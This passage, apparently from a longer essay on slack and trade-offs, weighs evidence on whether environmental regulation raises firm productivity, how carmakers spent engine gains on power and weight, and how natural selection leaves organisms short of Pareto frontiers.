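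Dow Chemical, for example, had to close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater from scrubbing hydrochloric gas with caustic soda. Its engineers redesigned the process to scrub with water first, which used less caustic soda and let them reuse part of the waste. The change cost $250,000, saved $2.4 million a year, and cut caustic waste by 6,000 tons a year.

The Robbins Company, a jewelry maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for breaking its discharge permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its plating water, reducing its water use from 500,000 gallons a week to 500. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000, so Robbins found a cheaper way to comply. Any profit from the rule depends on the savings in water, chemicals and disposal, which were over $115,000 a year and would have repaid the investment in about two years.

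Porter and van der Linde also cite a survey of 181 waste-reduction projects at 29 chemical plants. Only one of the projects raised costs overall. But the survey covered only projects that the plants had carried out, most often because of the cost of waste disposal, ahead of regulation, and managers trying to save money will mostly choose projects that do so. The survey is good evidence that some projects reduce waste without raising costs, but it doesn't show what happens when a rule forces every plant to cut emissions.

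### Two billion dollars against 102 billion

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that savings large enough to cover the cost of a rule are special cases. Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, and the estimated savings were less than $2 billion, according to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the debate. Palmer and her colleagues argued that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms, it would be hard not to find some that had gained. Officials at Dow and three other firms that Porter and van der Linde had praised said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their companies.

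The $2 billion figure may well be too low, because a firm whose new process raises its yield might not record the gain as an environmental saving. But the true figure would have to be over fifty times higher to cover the spending.

Ambec and colleagues describe an argument by the economist David Popp that explains how there can be success stories even when firms lose money overall. Returns to research are very uneven. If ten firms each spend $1 million looking for a cleaner process, and one of them saves $5 million while the others save nothing, the ten together lose $5 million. A researcher who collects success stories will find the one that gained.

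Porter and van der Linde also argued that forecasts exaggerate the cost of rules because they leave out innovation. In pulp and paper, for instance, the industry predicted a cost of $16.40 per ton, but the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. This supports the weak form but not the strong form, since the cost was still above zero.

### Why firms might leave savings unclaimed

Leibenstein's theory of X-efficiency already gave reasons to expect waste inside firms, and Ambec and colleagues review several reasons that apply to pollution. A manager may avoid a profitable project because it is risky for her career or disrupts her routine. She may also keep postponing it because the work comes now and the savings come later, and a regulation with a deadline overcomes this delay.

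In a model by Ambec and Philippe Barla, managers know more than the firm's head about the cost of new technology, so they can exaggerate it and keep the difference. Regulation reduces what they can keep, and the firm gains if this reduction exceeds the cost of complying. But the managers lose, so the change is a Pareto improvement only if we ignore their interests, which is similar to Stigler's complaint about ignoring leisure.

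Other firms lack information. In a Canadian program, groups of 10 to 15 small and medium-sized businesses attended four days of workshops, and each business received 90 hours of a consultant's time to find a profitable way to prevent pollution. All of the first 187 projects made money. Each business had also committed to adopting at least one of the consultant's recommendations, so that commitment, as well as the advice, may have contributed to the gains. The perfect record is also less impressive because the program looked specifically for profitable projects.

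Spillovers between firms can explain how regulation raises profits even when no firm is making a mistake. Suppose two firms could each spend $5 million developing a cleaner process that would save the firm $3 million and save its rival, which would copy it, another $3 million. A firm that does this alone loses $2 million, but if both do it, each gains $1 million. Neither will start without the other, so a rule that requires both to do it makes them better off. Like the two farmers choosing between pesticides, each firm is doing the best it can given what the other does, and the slack is in the industry as a whole.

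### Savings that engineers predicted in Michigan homes

All these explanations assume that the savings are real. The same question arises with home insulation and efficient furnaces. Engineers calculate that these would more than pay for themselves, yet many people don't buy them. Economists call this the energy-efficiency gap. They have usually explained it by ignorance, short-sightedness or difficulty in borrowing, and have paid less attention to the possibility that the calculations are wrong.

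Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested the calculations on about 30,000 low-income households in Michigan. A federal program offered these households free insulation, new furnaces and similar improvements. The researchers could not deny anyone the program, so they randomly chose about a quarter of the households and encouraged them to apply through phone calls, visits and help with paperwork. This raised participation from under 1% to about 6%.

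Random encouragement is the instrument here, as distance was in the nursing-home study. Fowlie and colleagues used the difference in energy use between the two groups to estimate that the improvements cut a home's energy use by about 20%.

That was much less than the engineers had predicted. The table shows the averages for households that joined because of the encouragement. The engineers discounted future savings at 3% a year, while the measured figure uses a 6% rate and is based on savings lasting 16 years. At 3%, the measured figure would be about $2,900, which is still well below the cost.

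| | Per home |
|---|---|
| Predicted savings on energy bills | $9,810 |
| Cost of the improvements | $4,585 |
| Measured savings on energy bills | $2,349 |

If the households had paid for the work themselves, their return would have been −2.3% a year. Even with the benefits of lower emissions included, the return to society was −7.8%, partly because some of what a household saves on its bills is a cost passed on to other customers.

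One possible explanation was that people had used the savings to keep their homes warmer, which would be a benefit in itself. The researchers sent surveyors with thermometers to several hundred homes on cold days. Improved homes were about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The way the program chose improvements may have made the overestimate worse. It paid only for improvements whose predicted savings at least equaled their cost. If the predictions contain errors, this test favors improvements whose savings the engineers overestimated. This is the first of the Goodhart mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

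The households' behavior also suggests burdens that the engineers left out. The improvements were free and worth thousands of dollars, and field staff made almost 7,000 visits and over 32,000 calls, yet about 94% of the encouraged households never got the improvements. Some were ineligible or dropped out during a long application. For others, the trouble of applying was probably a real burden, as the use of an engineer's time is for the dye works.

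The experiment covers one program for poorer households, and some improvements could pay for themselves even if the average one doesn't. It also doesn't show that factories lack slack, since the gains in the Indian textile plants were measured, not just predicted. But it is a good reason to distrust estimates of slack based on comparing people's choices with the recommendations from an engineer's model.

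### Effects on factories' productivity

The main American evidence on factories comes from the Clean Air Act. Each year, the government labels every county as meeting or failing the national standard for each of several pollutants. Plants that emit a pollutant face stricter rules in counties that fail its standard. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) uses nearly 1.2 million yearly plant records from 1972 to 1993. It compares polluting plants with non-polluting ones, and the same plants before and after their county's label changed.

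The stricter rules reduced total factor productivity at polluting plants by 2.6%. That estimate understates the loss, because regulated plants can raise their prices, which inflates productivity measured by revenue, and because the plants that suffered most may have closed. After correcting for both, Greenstone and colleagues estimate the loss at 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year.

A fall in measured productivity here need not mean that plants became more wasteful. If 3 of a plant's 100 workers start running a scrubber, which removes pollutants from its exhaust, output per worker falls by 3% because the measure includes their labor but not the cleaner air they produce. We would expect this result if plants could not cut pollution without giving up some output.

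Carbon monoxide was an exception. Rules against it were associated with productivity gains of about 1.5% to 2%, but the gains almost disappeared when the researchers stopped counting oil refineries as heavy emitters. Ambec and colleagues cite another study in which refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter rules, so the strong form may hold for refineries.

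Defenders of the hypothesis can object that the Clean Air Act mostly required plants to install particular equipment, whereas Porter recommended flexible rules. They can also say that innovation takes time, and a study of 17 industries in Quebec supports this point. Productivity fell in the first year after rules tightened, but gains by the third and fourth years more than made up for it. In the American data, however, the loss grew with time. When Greenstone and colleagues included effects from the two previous years, the estimated loss rose from 1.7% to 3.1% in the same group of plants.

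Benatti, Groiss and colleagues addressed both objections in *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, a European Central Bank working paper. They followed about three million firms in six countries between 2003 and 2019. Because few firms report their emissions, they estimated them from company accounts. They then compared high polluters with low ones for five years after rules tightened. A large tightening reduced productivity growth among high polluters by about a third on average over that period.

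Taxes and permits did less harm than emission limits, which is consistent with the narrow form. Subsidies for green technology eventually raised productivity, but taxpayers pay for them. Very large firms also gained after about three years, perhaps because they had more research experience and easier access to finance.

### Gains from closing weak firms in China

China offers better evidence for the strong form. In 1998 the government required firms in about half of the country's prefectures (administrative regions) to reduce sulfur dioxide emissions. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) compared these firms with unregulated firms elsewhere between 1996 and 2006. The regulated firms' productivity rose by 5% relative to that of unregulated firms in cleaner industries, but did not change in dirtier ones.

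Part of the gain came from surviving firms, which bought newer machinery and used materials more efficiently. Another part came when unproductive firms closed and labor, capital and sales moved to more productive ones. As in Syverson's industries, the owners and workers of the closed firms may have lost. These closures also differ from what happened at Dow, where a single firm became both cleaner and more profitable.

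The size of the gain depends on how researchers estimate it. *Induced Innovation from Environmental Regulation*, an earlier summary of work on the same policy, gave increases of 8.6% for clean firms and 1.7% for dirty ones. Chen, Wu and Yun (2025), in *The geography of pollution regulation and productivity*, used an instrument based on engineering considerations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about surviving firms, finding that their productivity grew more slowly over ten years. Initially productive firms lost the most. Chen and colleagues attribute this to those firms' greater efforts to cut pollution, though firms with little waste to remove would also have had fewer ways to recover the cost. Both studies found that weak firms closed, so that finding is more secure than the claim that regulation improved the firms that stayed open.

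### How often both goods improved

Nobody has counted the rules that raised both profits and environmental quality. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) comes closest, with a review of over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. Many of the studies with that result may have been too imprecise to detect a loss of 2% or 3%, so small losses and small gains both remain possible.

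Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions or whole countries than in studies of firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong form, because the benefits of innovation could spread through an economy over time. Another explanation may be that well-governed countries have both stricter rules and more productive firms. Against that explanation, Benatti and colleagues note that the studies in the review were more likely to support the strong form when they used an instrumental variable for regulation.

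On this evidence, individual projects have often improved both goods, and rules have sometimes done so across an industry. For heavy polluters as a group, improving both seems to be uncommon. Cleaner air has usually come with a modest loss of productivity, though it may be well worth that loss.

The loss is still surprising if weak factories have slack worth 10% to 20% of their output, since they could cover a 5% cost by removing some of it. But a plant can comply by installing a scrubber without changing the rest of its operations. Finding and removing slack takes managers' time and knowledge, and a shortage of these is often why the slack exists.

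## Cars: better engines spent on power and weight

Between 1980 and 2006, carmakers selling in the United States made their engines much more efficient, but they used most of the gain to make vehicles faster and heavier. The MIT economist Christopher Knittel estimated that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% if weight and engine power had stayed the same. It rose by about 15%. Slack played little part in this. New technology kept shifting the frontier, and buyers, fuel prices and regulations determined which goods improved. Pedestrians had little influence over these choices, and taller vehicles seem to have made crashes more deadly for them.

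### How Knittel measured progress

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, used data on nearly every model of car and light truck sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. Light trucks include pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles (SUVs). For a given manufacturing cost, he assumed that each model's fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg) follows

ln(*mpg*) = *T* + *β*₁ ln(*weight*) + *β*₂ ln(*horsepower*) + *β*₃ ln(*torque*) + other features + error.

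Torque, the engine's twisting force, matters most for towing, and horsepower for acceleration. The other features include diesel engines and manual gearboxes. *T* has one value for each year and rises when a car of the same weight and power goes further on a gallon than it would have the year before, so it measures the shift of the frontier.

The *β*s measure the trade-offs. For passenger cars, Knittel's preferred version of the model gives −0.419 for weight, −0.262 for horsepower and −0.045 for torque, though the torque estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A car that weighs 10% less therefore gets about 4% more miles per gallon, and one with 10% less horsepower gets nearly 3% more.

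*T* could also rise because carmakers spend more on each car, which would not be progress. Knittel had no data on manufacturing costs, so he added each model's price to the equation as a rough substitute. This lowered the estimated rise in *T* for cars only from 0.511 to 0.500. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because methods that let the trade-offs change over time gave estimates from 0.43 to 0.62, or between 53% and 86% more miles per gallon.

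### What the average car could have been

The table applies the preferred estimates to the average passenger car on sale. Between 1980 and 2006, weight rose from 3,042 to 3,455 pounds, horsepower from 111 to 247, and torque from 226 to 330 foot-pounds.

| Car | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|
| Average car in 1980 | 22.9 |
| The same car with 2006 technology | 38.2 |
| After adding the extra weight | 36.2 |
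| After adding the extra horsepower | 29.3 |
| After adding the extra torque | 28.8 |
| Actual average car in 2006 | 27.1 |

The second line multiplies 22.9 by *e*^0.511, or 1.67. Knittel's "nearly 60%" comes from the most conservative of his six versions. The horsepower line multiplies 36.2 by (247/111)^−0.262, or 0.81. The last drop, from 28.8 to 27.1, comes mostly from diesels becoming rarer and manual gearboxes losing the advantage they had in 1980.

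Measured on a logarithmic scale, about a third of the technical gain went to fuel economy and more than half went to weight and power. Drivers got quicker cars in return, with the estimated time to reach 60 miles per hour falling from about 13 seconds to 8.

Buyers also switched to larger types of vehicle. Light trucks rose from about 20% of sales in 1980 to 51% in 2004. Over those years, fuel economy improved by about 20% for new cars and 16% for new light trucks, but by less than 6.5% for all new vehicles together.

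### Little slack between models

Knittel's figures imply that a typical model's fuel economy was within roughly 10% of what his equation predicted from its weight, power and other recorded features. By contrast, a factory near the top of its industry makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Some carmakers did better than others, and Knittel's 2009 working paper ranks Honda first for passenger cars and Volvo first for light trucks. But a carmaker would have gained much less from copying the best rival than it did from 26 years of new technology.

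The close fit doesn't rule out waste that every carmaker shared, because the equation describes average practice.

At any one time, then, carmakers could add little power without losing fuel economy. Doubling a car's horsepower with the technology of the day would have cut its fuel economy by about 17%. Yet over the whole period, average horsepower more than doubled and fuel economy improved. Someone who compared only the start and end dates might conclude that carmakers could have provided more of both in 1980.

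### Fuel prices and standards

Progress was fastest in the early 1980s, at about 3.5% a year for cars, compared with an average of about 1.9% over the full period. Gasoline was expensive then, and the federal fuel-economy standard for cars rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985. The timing fits the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation encourages innovation, but high fuel prices would have encouraged it too. The inflation-adjusted price of gasoline fell by 30% between 1980 and 2004, and the standard for cars stopped rising in 1990.

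The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tracked new vehicles since 1975. Its latest *Automotive Trends Report* (EPA, 2026) shows that fuel economy rose rapidly until 1987, fell slowly until 2004, and has risen since. Average weight and horsepower rose steadily during the decline, so they slightly more than offset the technical gains.

Since 2004, gains from better engines have gone partly to fuel economy and partly to power and weight. Average fuel economy has risen by 41%, to a record 27.2 mpg in model year 2024, while horsepower and weight have generally increased, to 258 horsepower and 4,354 pounds. EPA attributes much of the extra weight and power to the continuing switch to SUVs. New technology made each type of vehicle both more economical and more powerful.

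Electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles account for part of the improvement. Without them, the 2024 average would have been 25.6 mpg, about 33% above 2004. Seven large manufacturers improved their averages between 2019 and 2024 but would have shown a decline without these vehicles.

Tighter standards probably helped redirect the gain towards fuel economy, but they weren't the only cause. Knittel notes that average fuel economy rose by roughly 10% between 2004 and 2008, when gasoline prices rose by more than 70%. Most of the tightening came later. The EPA figures can't separate the effects of prices, standards and cheaper batteries.

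The federal government has removed most of the regulatory pressure. EPA eliminated its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. In September, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the fuel-economy standards, cut the fleet average it expects for 2031 from 50.4 mpg to 34.9, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026). The fleet averaged about 30.1 mpg in 2024 on the official compliance test, which gives higher figures than EPA's estimates of real-world driving. According to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026), the change will mainly affect cars from model year 2028, and Congress had already set the fines for missing the standards to zero in July 2025.

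The government expects the new rule to cut the average price of a vehicle by $1,300. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, replied that NHTSA itself predicts that each person will spend $1,600 more on gasoline. Both sides treat fuel economy as something buyers pay for up front and recover later. Gasoline cost nearly $4.50 a gallon when NHTSA announced the rule, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). If gasoline stays that expensive, buyers may want fuel-efficient cars even without the standards.

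### Targets that made cars heavier

Many governments set easier fuel-economy targets for larger or heavier vehicles. Ito and Sallee (2015), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, explain that this can spread the cost of complying more evenly across firms. A single target would be harder for a maker of large vans to meet than for a maker of small hatchbacks. But the easier targets also give carmakers a reason to build larger vehicles.

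In Japan, the fuel-economy target falls in steps as a car's weight rises. Suppose a car under 1,200 kilograms must travel 18 kilometres per litre, and a car at or above that weight only 16. A 1,190-kilogram model that gets 17 fails. If the manufacturer adds 10 kilograms, the model passes, even though it now burns slightly more fuel.

Ito and Sallee found that models cluster at the weights where the target drops. If carmakers ignored these steps, the number of models would change smoothly with weight. In a draft of their study, they estimated that this clustering affects 10% of Japanese vehicles. They put the harm from the extra weight at $1,500 per affected car, or about $700 million a year. The published version (2018) confirms that the regulation made vehicles heavier.

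American fuel-economy targets came to depend on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its four wheels, so a carmaker could comply with a lower average mpg by selling bigger vehicles. Before these rules took effect, Knittel calculated that meeting the Obama administration's goal of 35.5 mpg by 2016 would require smaller or less powerful vehicles, or fewer trucks, even if technology advanced unusually fast. But his forecast did not account for the footprint rule. Average footprint has generally grown since EPA began tracking it in 2008.

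American rules also set separate targets for cars and trucks. An SUV generally counts as a truck if it has four-wheel drive or exceeds a weight threshold, and truck SUVs now make up half of all new vehicles. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), NHTSA blames earlier "regulatory distortions" for designs that buyers did not want. The Department of Transportation says the classification also discouraged carmakers from building hatchbacks, wagons and other small vehicles. NHTSA will change the classification from 2030.

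The department was defending a rollback, so it had a reason to blame the old rules. Light trucks had also passed half of sales by 2004, before footprint-based targets could have affected cars. The Japanese evidence is stronger because it is hard to see why else so many models would cluster at exactly the weights where the target changes.

### Taller hoods and pedestrian deaths

A taller vehicle is more likely to strike a pedestrian in the chest or head. In *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, Tyndall (2024) matched American crash records with vehicle dimensions. Controlling for the recorded circumstances of each crash, he found that an extra 10 centimetres of front-end height was associated with a 22% higher risk that the pedestrian died. About 9.1% of pedestrians hit by a vehicle die (Streetsblog USA, 2024), so a 22% increase would mean about two more deaths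 for every hundred people hit.

SSTI's *Vehicle hoods are now four inches taller and 22 percent more deadly* (2024) reports that in Tyndall's data on over 3,400 crashes, the same extra height raised the risk of death by 81% for children and 21% for adults aged 18 to 65.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by car insurers, found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Hu, Monfort and Cicchino used profile photographs to measure the fronts of vehicles in 17,897 crashes in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (2024). Vehicles with hoods over 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than smaller vehicles with hoods under 30 inches.

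Researchers can't assign hood heights at random, and people who buy tall pickups may drive them differently or on faster roads. The studies also cover only people already hit by a vehicle, so they miss any effect of height on how often collisions happen. But the physical explanation is straightforward, and both studies found an effect in the same direction. Tyndall estimates that limiting front-end height to 1.25 metres, roughly that of a Honda CR-V, would save 509 lives a year in the United States, and that a limit of 3.6 feet (about 1.1 metres) would save 1,350.

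IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* notes that weight matters little in pedestrian crashes, whereas height determines where the vehicle strikes the body. A carmaker could therefore build a heavy, powerful car with a low front and spare pedestrians much of the harm. Lowering the hood might reduce engine space or take away the tough look that some buyers like, but it would not sacrifice most of what the technical gains had provided. Pedestrian safety is an omitted good here because the person who benefits from a lower hood is usually not the person buying the car.

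### Did buyers simply get what they wanted?

One reply to Knittel's finding is that buyers wanted power and size, so they lost nothing they valued. This is convincing for goods that only the buyer enjoys or pays for, such as acceleration and gasoline. As gasoline got cheaper, many buyers had good reason to prefer acceleration to fuel savings. They also gave up only a possible improvement, since the average car was quicker and more fuel-efficient in 2006 than in 1980. In Neth's terms, a buyer who would have preferred the 38-mpg car suffered an ideal loss but probably no actual loss.

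The reply fails for harms that fall on other people. The average car in 2006 burned about 40% more fuel per mile than it would have with the same technology at 1980 weight and power, and everyone bears the effects of the extra carbon dioxide. Pedestrians are also affected by the hood heights of cars they did not choose. Knittel does not conclude whether society gained or lost, because he estimated what was technically possible, not what it was worth.

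Some of the demand for heavy cars may also be self-defeating. If drivers buy heavy cars to protect themselves from other people's heavy cars, each purchase gives other drivers more reason to do the same. Like the two farmers who both use the pesticide, drivers could all be choosing sensibly and still prefer that everyone's car were lighter.

A higher gasoline tax would make buyers consider carbon emissions and give carmakers a reason to use more of the next technical gain to improve fuel economy. It would help pedestrians only if it also led people to buy vehicles with lower fronts.

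## Natural selection and the limits of organisms

Natural selection has worked on organisms for far longer than competition has worked on carmakers, so we might expect organisms to have little slack left. Some animals' shapes suggest that these animals can get better at one task only by getting worse at another, though biologists dispute the statistics. But selection leaves some slack, because chance outweighs the effect of small improvements, especially in small populations. In a long experiment on bacteria, many abilities decayed even though losing them probably brought no benefit.

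### Forms between the extremes

In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2012) worked out what organisms should look like if selection has removed all slack. They describe an organism by its measurable traits, such as the length and depth of its beak. Each task has one best form, called its archetype, and performance falls with distance from that form. Fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving offspring, rises with performance at each task.

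Suppose the best beak for probing flowers is 20 millimetres long and 8 deep, and the best for cracking seeds is 10 long and 8 deep. A beak 16 long and 11 deep is at a distance of 5 from the probing beak and 6.7 from the cracking beak. Reducing its depth to 8 would cut these distances to 4 and 6, so the bird would get better at both tasks.

The same reasoning applies to any two archetypes, *a* and *b*, and any form *v*.

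1. If *v* is off the straight line through *a* and *b*, let *p* be the nearest point on that line. By Pythagoras' theorem, |*v* − *a*|² = |*v* − *p*|² + |*p* − *a*|², and likewise for *b*. So *p* is closer than *v* to both archetypes.
2. If *p* lies beyond one end, say beyond *a*, then *a* is closer than *p* to both archetypes.
3. Between *a* and *b*, the two distances add up to |*a* − *b*|. They cannot add up to less anywhere, so no form is closer to one archetype without being further from the other.

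The Pareto frontier is therefore the line segment from *a* to *b*. With three tasks it is a triangle. Moving a form from outside the triangle to the triangle's nearest point brings it closer to all three corners, but moving a form that is already inside takes it farther from at least one. With *k* tasks, the frontier is the convex hull of the archetypes, the set of all their weighted averages. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (2013) traces this geometry to location theory, which covers problems such as where to put a warehouse that serves several towns.

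An organism's place on the frontier depends on its habitat. Let *cᵢ* be the fitness lost for each small increase in the squared distance from archetype *aᵢ*. At the fittest form, a small change in any direction leaves fitness the same, so

*c*₁(*v* − *a*₁) + … + *c*ₖ(*v* − *a*ₖ) = 0,

and *v* is the average of the archetypes weighted by the *cᵢ*. If *c* is 3 for probing and 1 for cracking, the fittest beak is 17.5 millimetres long. When performance drops very steeply away from each archetype, however, this point can be the least fit on the line, and selection favors specialists.

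The lines are straight only if distance from the archetype is measured the same way for every task. Otherwise they curve, usually mildly, but the corners remain.

### Testing for triangles

Shoval and colleagues found these shapes in several older data sets.

| Data | Shape | Tasks suggested by the ends or corners | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molar teeth of 29 rodent species | Line | Eating plants; eating animals | Not given |
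| Beaks and bodies of Darwin's ground finches | Triangle | Probing for nectar and insects; crushing large, hard seeds; crushing small, soft seeds | Below 0.0001 |
| Leaf-cutter ants of one species | Triangle | Nursing and gardening; foraging; soldiering | Below 0.0001 |
| Wing shape and body mass of 108 bat species | Triangle | Catching insects among plants; catching insects high in the air; eating large prey | Below 0.03 |
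| Gene activity in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* | Line | Growing; surviving stress | Below 0.0001 |

The finch data include five measurements of each bird, but two dimensions, roughly body size and beak shape, account for 99% of the variation. To test whether the birds form a triangle when plotted on those two dimensions, the researchers divided the area of the smallest triangle around the points by the area of the smallest convex shape around them. A perfect triangle scores 1, and the finches score 1.07. The researchers then made 10,000 artificial data sets by drawing each trait separately from its observed values, which removes any relationship between the traits. None of these sets scored as low as the real finches.

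The bat result depends partly on one extreme species. But all four species nearest that corner hunt insects high in the air, which few of the other bats do, and this supports the interpretation. The bacterial line is less convincing than it looks from its *P* value, because the researchers measured each gene's share of total activity. When the share of growth genes rises, the combined share of the other genes must fall.

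The choice of measurements matters too. The rodents line up by diet only after the researchers adjust for tooth size. Without that adjustment, the teeth fall on a different line that mostly reflects body size, much as differences in wealth hide the trade-off between spending on cars and spending on houses.

### Shared ancestry

In 2013 the biologist Pim Edelaar objected that the test treats data points as independent when many are not. The finch data, for example, include populations of the same six species from different islands. Counting such closely related populations as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. In their *Response to comment* (2013), Shoval and colleagues reported that the predictions were still well supported in tests that avoided this problem.

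Mikami and Iwasaki (2021) argued in *The flipping t-ratio test* that shared ancestry is a serious problem for the triangle test. Suppose three ancestral species each have 20 descendants that still resemble them. The 60 species form three clumps, and three clumps usually make a triangle. Drawing the traits separately breaks this pattern into as many as nine clumps, which look much less triangular. The real data would therefore pass the test even if the three ancestors differed only by chance.

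Defenders of the theory now use a stricter method called SibSwap, which exchanges trait values only among related species. *Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass* applies it to a family tree of 1,345 species and concludes that several trade-offs shape sperm length. Such a test can make ancestry a less likely explanation, but it can't show that the corners are the best forms for particular tasks, since the way an animal develops can also tie its traits together. Shoval and colleagues propose testing the theory more directly by looking for a mutant that performs better at every task. Finding one would refute the theory for that organism.

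Even a genuine triangle would leave room for slack in traits that nobody measured. A finch might have an ideal beak for its diet but copy its DNA with avoidable errors, and so perform worse at every task than it could.

### Measuring bacteria against a calculated frontier

In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (2012), Schuetz and colleagues calculated a frontier from a metabolic model, which avoids the problem of inferring one from the shape of the data. They then compared it with measured rates of chemical reactions in nine species of bacteria. The model's three objectives were to maximize the energy obtained from food, maximize the new cell material built, and keep total reaction rates low, which reduces the amount of enzyme needed. The bacteria were close to the frontier but not on it.

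Schuetz and colleagues suggest that bacteria stay slightly below the Pareto frontier because this reduces the adjustment they need when conditions change. If so, the gap keeps them ready for change, and it is not slack for an organism that benefits from that readiness.

Bacteria can fall short of the best possible performance in a particular environment. *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems* describes an experiment by Ibarra and colleagues in which *E. coli* evolved in the laboratory until it reached the growth rate that a metabolic model had predicted to be optimal.

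### The drift barrier

Organisms that are slightly better adapted than their neighbors can still die young by bad luck. Such luck affects which gene variants spread, and its effect is larger in smaller populations. Biologists call this effect genetic drift and measure its strength by the effective population size, *N*ₑ, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. *N*ₑ is usually smaller than the number of living individuals.

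Consider a new variant that raises the fitness of an asexual organism by a small fraction *s*. In an idealized population of size *N*, the population geneticist Motoo Kimura's formula gives the probability that it eventually spreads to every member as approximately

2*s* / (1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*)).

A variant with no effect on fitness has a 1/*N* chance of spreading through a whole population of size *N*. Suppose a helpful variant has a selective advantage, *s*, of 0.00001. In a population of 10,000, it is only 10% more likely to spread than a neutral variant, and an equally harmful variant is only 10% less likely. In a population of a million, the helpful variant is 20 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, and the harmful variant almost never does.

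Selection has little power over improvements in fitness much smaller than 1/*N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) call this limit the drift barrier in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*. In a larger effective population, selection can act on smaller differences, so optimization pressure is stronger.

They apply the idea to errors in copying DNA. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a variant that causes more of them carries a cost equal to

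(extra harmful mutations per generation) × (harm per mutation) × (generations each mutation stays with the variant).

In an asexual organism, a mutation that reduces fitness by *s* lasts about 1/*s* generations before selection removes it. The harm and the duration cancel, so a variant that raises the mutation rate reduces fitness by the number of extra harmful mutations it causes per generation. A variant that lowers the rate increases fitness by the number it prevents. If *U* is the number of harmful mutations per genome per generation, a variant that prevents a tenth of them has an advantage of *U*/10. With an effective population of 10 million, selection would stop favoring such variants once *U* fell to about one in a million. Sex weakens selection on the mutation rate further by separating variants that change the rate from the mutations that result, usually within about two generations.

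Humans have about 12 mutations per billion DNA letters per generation. That is about 1,600 times the rate in the single-celled pond organism *Tetrahymena*, whose effective population is over 100 million by some estimates. Across bacteria, single-celled organisms with nuclei, plants and animals, Lynch and colleagues found that the mutation rate in protein-coding DNA was about 5.5 times lower for each tenfold increase in effective population. Their theory predicts a tenfold drop, and they attribute part of the shortfall to important DNA outside genes, which the measure leaves out in complex organisms.

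This relationship is partly built into the method. The researchers estimated *N*ₑ by dividing a species' genetic variation by its mutation rate, so overestimating the mutation rate leads to underestimating the population size.

*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates that baker's yeast has over 3,000 times as many mutations per generation as the drift barrier would allow, and *E. coli* about 2,000 times as many. If those estimates are right, drift alone can't explain why selection has not made copying more accurate. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* also questions whether the theory explains differences among mammals, whose effective population sizes vary much less.

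One possibility is that greater accuracy would take resources the cell needs elsewhere, in which case the extra mutations are not slack. Lynch and colleagues think this unlikely because copying the genome takes less than 1% of a cell's energy. Another possibility is that random changes to the copying machinery usually make it worse, which pushes the error rate up. Bacteria can evolve greater accuracy when errors become more harmful. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, bacteria that lacked one DNA repair system evolved lower mutation rates, apparently by improving other parts of the machinery.

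The drift barrier leaves only a little slack for each improvement that selection misses, but the total could be substantial. With an effective population of 10,000, selection can miss improvements worth up to roughly 0.01% of fitness each, and a thousand of them would add up to about 10%. Breeders, who choose the parents themselves, can select much more strongly on the traits they measure.

### Twelve populations on a diet of sugar

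In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations. The only food in the flask that the ancestors could use is the sugar glucose. The researchers freeze samples so they can later grow descendants and ancestors together and see which multiply faster.

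Leiby and Marx (2014) reported in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* that fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% after 20,000 generations. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) found in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* that it was still rising after 50,000 generations, though more and more slowly. A curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levels off.

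These populations contain at least five million cells each, and their environment hardly changes, yet selection for one simple goal was still producing improvements after 25 years. Judging by their descendants, the ancestors grew at no more than about 59% (1/1.7) of the achievable rate. They may still have been well adapted to their previous environment, because moving them to the flask created room for improvement, as the new cleaning machine did in the kitchen with the old rota.

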